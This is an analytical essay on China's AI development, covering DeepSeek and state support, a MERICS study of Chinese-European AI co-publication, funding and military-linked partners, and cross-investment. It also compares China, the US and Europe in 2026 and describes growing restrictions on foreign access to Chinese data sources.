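DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a private hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. The company said it had used just 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, though some outsiders believe it had access to many more. It combined known techniques to get more out of each chip and developed its own methods for passing data between chips.

Sceptics of industrial policy see DeepSeek as a case of the state succeeding by not intervening, since the company was privately funded and was not on the national team. MERICS draws a similar lesson for Europe, arguing that companies that start with little state support can be the most disruptive and that efforts to make AI firms serve nationalist goals rarely work.

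The other interpretation is that the state helped create the conditions for DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's engineers were mostly young graduates of Chinese universities. Hangzhou's government had supported start-ups with money and other incentives, Beijing had encouraged open-source software for years, and Chinese and American restrictions kept the leading American chatbots out of the Chinese market.

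On the evidence, the second reading better explains why China has many capable AI companies, while the first better explains why DeepSeek was the one to break through. No official picked DeepSeek, but it is only one of dozens of firms, most of which had the same surroundings and achieved much less. Its success is also a weak argument against state funding for chips, because a small team can improve a model's design within months, while a chip factory costs billions and may take years to produce anything worth selling.

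DeepSeek also depended on the American chips that Beijing wants to replace. In 2025 it considered Huawei's 910C inadequate for training. Serving R1 to users was also difficult. When testers tried the model on 18 Chinese platforms that February, many answers were slow, incomplete or missing. The state has since taken a closer interest in the company, and some employees reportedly face travel restrictions.

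## How China compares with the United States and Europe

DeepSeek hired mostly from Chinese universities, but those universities have worked with foreign researchers for decades. *AI Entanglements*, the one report on AI that von Carnap co-wrote, has four authors and measures how closely connected Chinese and European AI had become by 2022.

### Joint papers

Arcesati and colleagues found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author in mainland China or Hong Kong and at least one in Europe, defined as the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers, for a long list of AI terms and kept the papers that OpenAlex also classed as AI. They excluded papers with more than 20 authors because these are weak evidence that any two institutions work closely together. They assigned companies to the country of their headquarters,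 so a Siemens researcher in Beijing counted as German and a Huawei researcher in Germany counted as Chinese.

Joint Chinese-European papers rose from about 5 per cent of Europe's AI output in 2017 to about 10 per cent in 2021. Their share of China's output rose only from 6 to 8 per cent, because China's total output grew faster than Europe's.

Britain produced about a sixth of Europe's AI papers but took part in 47 per cent of those written jointly with China. By 2021, 21 per cent of British AI papers had a Chinese co-author, up from 11 per cent in 2017, while papers with British co-authors made up only about 3 per cent of China's English-language output. The authors see a possible dependency here, and suspect that many of the "European" authors were Chinese nationals studying in Europe. A paper that such a student writes with a former supervisor in China counts as joint, but Britain would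 lose that student's work too if the ties ended.

The method misses research published only in Chinese, which made up roughly 80 per cent of China's AI papers in 2020. Arcesati and colleagues checked CNKI, the largest Chinese repository of academic papers, found very few joint papers there and left it out. The omission hardly changes the number of joint papers, but it exaggerates their importance to China. They were 7 per cent of China's English-language output, and would be less than 2 per cent of the total if Chinese-language papers were included.

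The study also leaves out patents, captures little unpublished company research and does not measure quality. Its topic labels are rough. The most common label on the joint papers is quantum mechanics (10,329 papers), ahead of machine learning (9,278). The search terms included general words such as "algorithm" and "parameter", so some of these papers probably have little to do with AI.

### Funders and military partners

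Only about half of the joint papers covered by the report named a funder, and 80 per cent of those named a Chinese one. Disclosed Chinese funding therefore covers about 40 per cent of all the papers, or nearly 15,000, not 80 per cent. The papers that named no funder may have had Chinese money, European money or no outside money.

Even the 40 per cent is approximate, because the chart behind it counts each mention of a funder separately (37,877 of 47,745 mentions were Chinese), and papers that disclosed funding named between two and three funders on average. A paper with three Chinese grants and one European grant adds three to the Chinese total. Chinese government programmes provided about 60 per cent of the disclosed funding. One of them, a national programme that ties research money to strategic priorities, supported 1,823 papers.

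European researchers wrote 16,386 of the papers with people at Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties to. That is 44 per cent, though Arcesati and colleagues call it roughly half. Many of these partners are nominally civilian. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", for example, are universities under the industry ministry. They supply the arms industry with research and staff, but they also work with Europeans on medical and environmental AI. One of the seven, Beihang University in Beijing, had 1,981 joint papers. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, had 1,081.

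It is often hard to judge the risk of a collaboration from the partner institution's name alone. The authors left Tsinghua University out of their risk assessment even though it does important military AI research. Shenzhen University, which appears on 581 papers, has a national laboratory for automated target recognition, but the authors could not tell whether any of those papers' co-authors worked there.

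### Investment in both directions

China and Europe had much weaker ties in investment than in research. Investors based in China took part in 98 of the 8,037 funding deals that European AI companies closed from 2017 to 2022, or 1.2 per cent. Investors based in Europe took part in 81 of 2,165 deals for Chinese companies, or 3.7 per cent. Another study put the American share of Chinese AI deals at 17 per cent between 2015 and 2021.

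These are shares of deals, not of money. The deals with European participation raised about €11.2 billion for Chinese companies, but that total includes money from all the other investors. The 1.2 per cent is probably too low, because Chinese-controlled funds with headquarters elsewhere do not count as Chinese. The 3.7 per cent may be too high, because the data come from Crunchbase, a commercial database that captures most Chinese deals with foreign investors but probably misses more of the purely domestic ones. Crunchbase lists 1,194 Chinese AI companies that raised money in those six years. Beraja and colleagues' count, which is broader and covers a longer period, includes far more state-backed firms than that.

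A small investment can still matter. SynSense, which makes chips modelled on the brain, grew out of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich and received €200,000 in EU research money. Most of its capital came from China, and it reportedly moved its headquarters there in 2020.

### Case by case, or a ban

Arcesati and colleagues recommend judging each partnership by its risks and oppose ending cooperation with China altogether, mainly because the same technique often has both harmless and harmful uses. Computer vision, for example, can find cancer cells or pick out the faces of an ethnic minority. Chinese researchers can read most published European work anyway, so ending cooperation would stop only part of the transfer of knowledge.

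Europe would also lose something, since joint papers are cited more often than European papers. In 1997 a French institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a joint laboratory, LIAMA, partly to help Chinese scientists publish abroad. By 2023 its Chinese host was a world-class AI institute from which a European partner could expect to learn. But the host also works closely with China's police, and the authors doubt that any government would approve LIAMA's old biometric recognition projects today.

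The best argument for tighter limits is that case-by-case judgment only works if somebody examines each case. An export-control officer at one European university said that its scientists routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with Chinese partners linked to the military or security services. Most of it was not the basic research that EU export controls exempt. A national authority had recently stopped one such project, with a Chinese defence university, over software that was not on any control list.

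Some of the published work is hard to defend. Arcesati and colleagues list a 2017 paper on missile guidance by researchers at Cranfield University in Britain and the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich co-wrote a paper with a Chinese army university on recognising buildings in remote-sensing images. Scientists also pass on skills while they work together, so the argument that China could read the results anyway is only a partial defence.

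A flat ban on partners under direct military command seems reasonable on this evidence, and the authors accept cut-offs where the risk is prohibitive. It would affect few joint papers, as the National University of Defense Technology accounts for about 3 per cent of them. Extending the ban to every university with defence ties would affect 44 per cent, including a good deal of medical research. For those universities the authors' approach makes more sense, provided governments pay for the advisers and checks it needs.

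### Who led before the chatbots

Arcesati and colleagues relied on an earlier American study, with data up to 2019, to compare China with the United States and Europe. By then, China clearly led in computer vision research. It was narrowing the American and European lead in robotics and had at least caught up with the EU in language processing.

China looked stronger in research papers than in models. *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland*, a German study from January 2023, attributed nearly three-quarters of the world's foundation models to the United States and about 15 per cent to China. Both assessments are now out of date because they predate the public release of Chinese chatbots.

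### The three regions in 2026

The figures below all come from the broadest recent comparison, the *AI Index Report 2026* by HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
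| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 3.0% |
| Share of GitHub AI projects with at least 10 stars, 2025 | 31.7% | 11.0% | 24.5% |

Epoch AI, a research group, picks the notable models by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. A strong Chinese model that few foreigners notice could therefore be missing. The 2025 list included 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba.

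China's lead in AI patents is much less impressive when citations are considered. About 52 per cent of patent citations to AI patents go to American patents, and about 30 per cent to Chinese ones. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, but that should raise citations to Chinese patents too.

In May 2023 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks, according to The Next Web (2026). By March 2026 the gap had nearly closed on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) expresses this as a lead of 2.7 per cent, but a percentage means little on a rating scale whose zero point is arbitrary. If the points work like chess ratings, voters would prefer the American model about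 56 times out of 100.

American companies have since released stronger models. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but they are some months behind the leading American models, which are closed. Europe is far behind in both open-weight and closed models.

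*Compute.* Capacity is a better measure of compute than the number of data centres, which is almost useless for comparing countries. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, yet China had more than 500 centres for AI computing alone by June 2026. Worldwide, the main chip designers had supplied the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. China's reported AI capacity in July 2026 equals about 2.5 million H100s on paper, or roughly a seventh of that total. China's share in July was probably smaller, because the world total had been more than tripling every year and many Chinese centres stand partly idle.

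*Talent.* The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. The United States contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 64 in 2021, while China rose from 33 to 41. Arcesati and colleagues thought in 2023 that Europe could attract Chinese scientists whom the United States was shutting out. The fall in researchers moving to the United States does not by itself show that they are choosing Europe. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head.

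*Investment.* The Next Web reports that private AI investment in the United States is 23 times as large as in China. This overstates the US lead, because the state supplies so much of China's venture money. Adding that money would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because the $184 billion that Beraja and colleagues traced to government funds was spread over 24 years, an average of less than $8 billion a year.

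Surveys define AI use so differently that no ranking of adoption is reliable. Stanford HAI reports that 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, and 70 per cent used generative AI in at least one business function. Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI. China's "AI Plus" target of 70 per cent by 2027 refers to devices and software agents, so it cannot be compared with either source's figures.

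The judgement about Chinese research has held up best among the older ones. China now leads in publications and citations across AI as a whole, and it installs more industrial robots than any other country. The German model count has held up poorly, since China produced 30 of the 95 notable models of 2025, although the two lists use different criteria. In 2023 many Europeans worried that their ideas and talent would mainly benefit the United States and China. Europe has almost a fifth of the world's citations but only two notable models, so that worry has not yet been disproved.

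### What outsiders can no longer see

Any comparison with China also depends on which Chinese sources foreigners can access. In *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, Brussee and von Carnap (2024) found that restrictions on access were growing fastest in technology policy. Von Carnap left his post as a MERICS analyst in autumn 2023 and signed the report as an independent researcher.

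Several of the closed sources matter for AI. The company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha block foreign users, and Wind, the leading provider of financial data, cut foreign access from 2022. CNKI suspended part of its service to subscribers abroad. The science ministry stopped publishing the value of grants for national key projects after 2019, and by early 2024 it had not released its five-year plan for science and technology, which was due in 2022.

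Brussee and von Carnap used the serial numbers on official documents to measure how much the government withholds. If numbers 5 and 7 are public but 6 is not, the government has withheld number 6. They found that the State Council published 88 per cent of its documents in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2022. They also collected the titles of unpublished documents mentioned in public ones, and found that disclosure on science and innovation had been falling gradually since 2017.

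They tested access from abroad separately. They tried to open 517 government websites and China's 1,000 most popular sites from nine virtual servers around the world and two systems in Germany. They also checked from inside China whether each site was working. On average, 74 per cent of the government sites loaded, compared with about 91 per cent of the commercial ones. Only 3 per cent of the government sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Another 10 per cent had faulty servers, and about 13 per cent failed for other technical reasons, such as bottlenecks at the few points where foreign traffic enters China.

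In July 2023 Brussee and von Carnap also checked 3,863 links to official documents from 2021. They found that 78 per cent still worked, and only 2 per cent led to a working website that had removed the document. These figures are consistent with their conclusion that China is curating its information rather than closing itself off, but the few sources it has closed are unusually useful.

Foreign analysts will struggle to find out which public fund owns part of a start-up without company records, and they cannot properly compare what China and Europe spend on the same field if grant values are missing. They can still see China's big plans but much less of the messy implementation. Brussee and von Carnap expect this to encourage extreme views that China is about to collapse or take over the world. This lack of information also weakens the case-by-case approach of *AI Entanglements*, because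 a university cannot assess a Chinese laboratory whose funding and owners it cannot look up.

How long the change will last is debatable. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) reports signs of a long-term trend towards greater restriction, whereas earlier crackdowns were temporary, though it notes that the present is being compared with an unusually open period. Wallace (2024), in *How Do We Know What's Happening in China?*, agrees that research on China has become harder but thinks careful analysis is still possible for those who know where to look. In AI, that depends on the question. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test how good it is, but it is much harder to find out how much public money went into a model like it.
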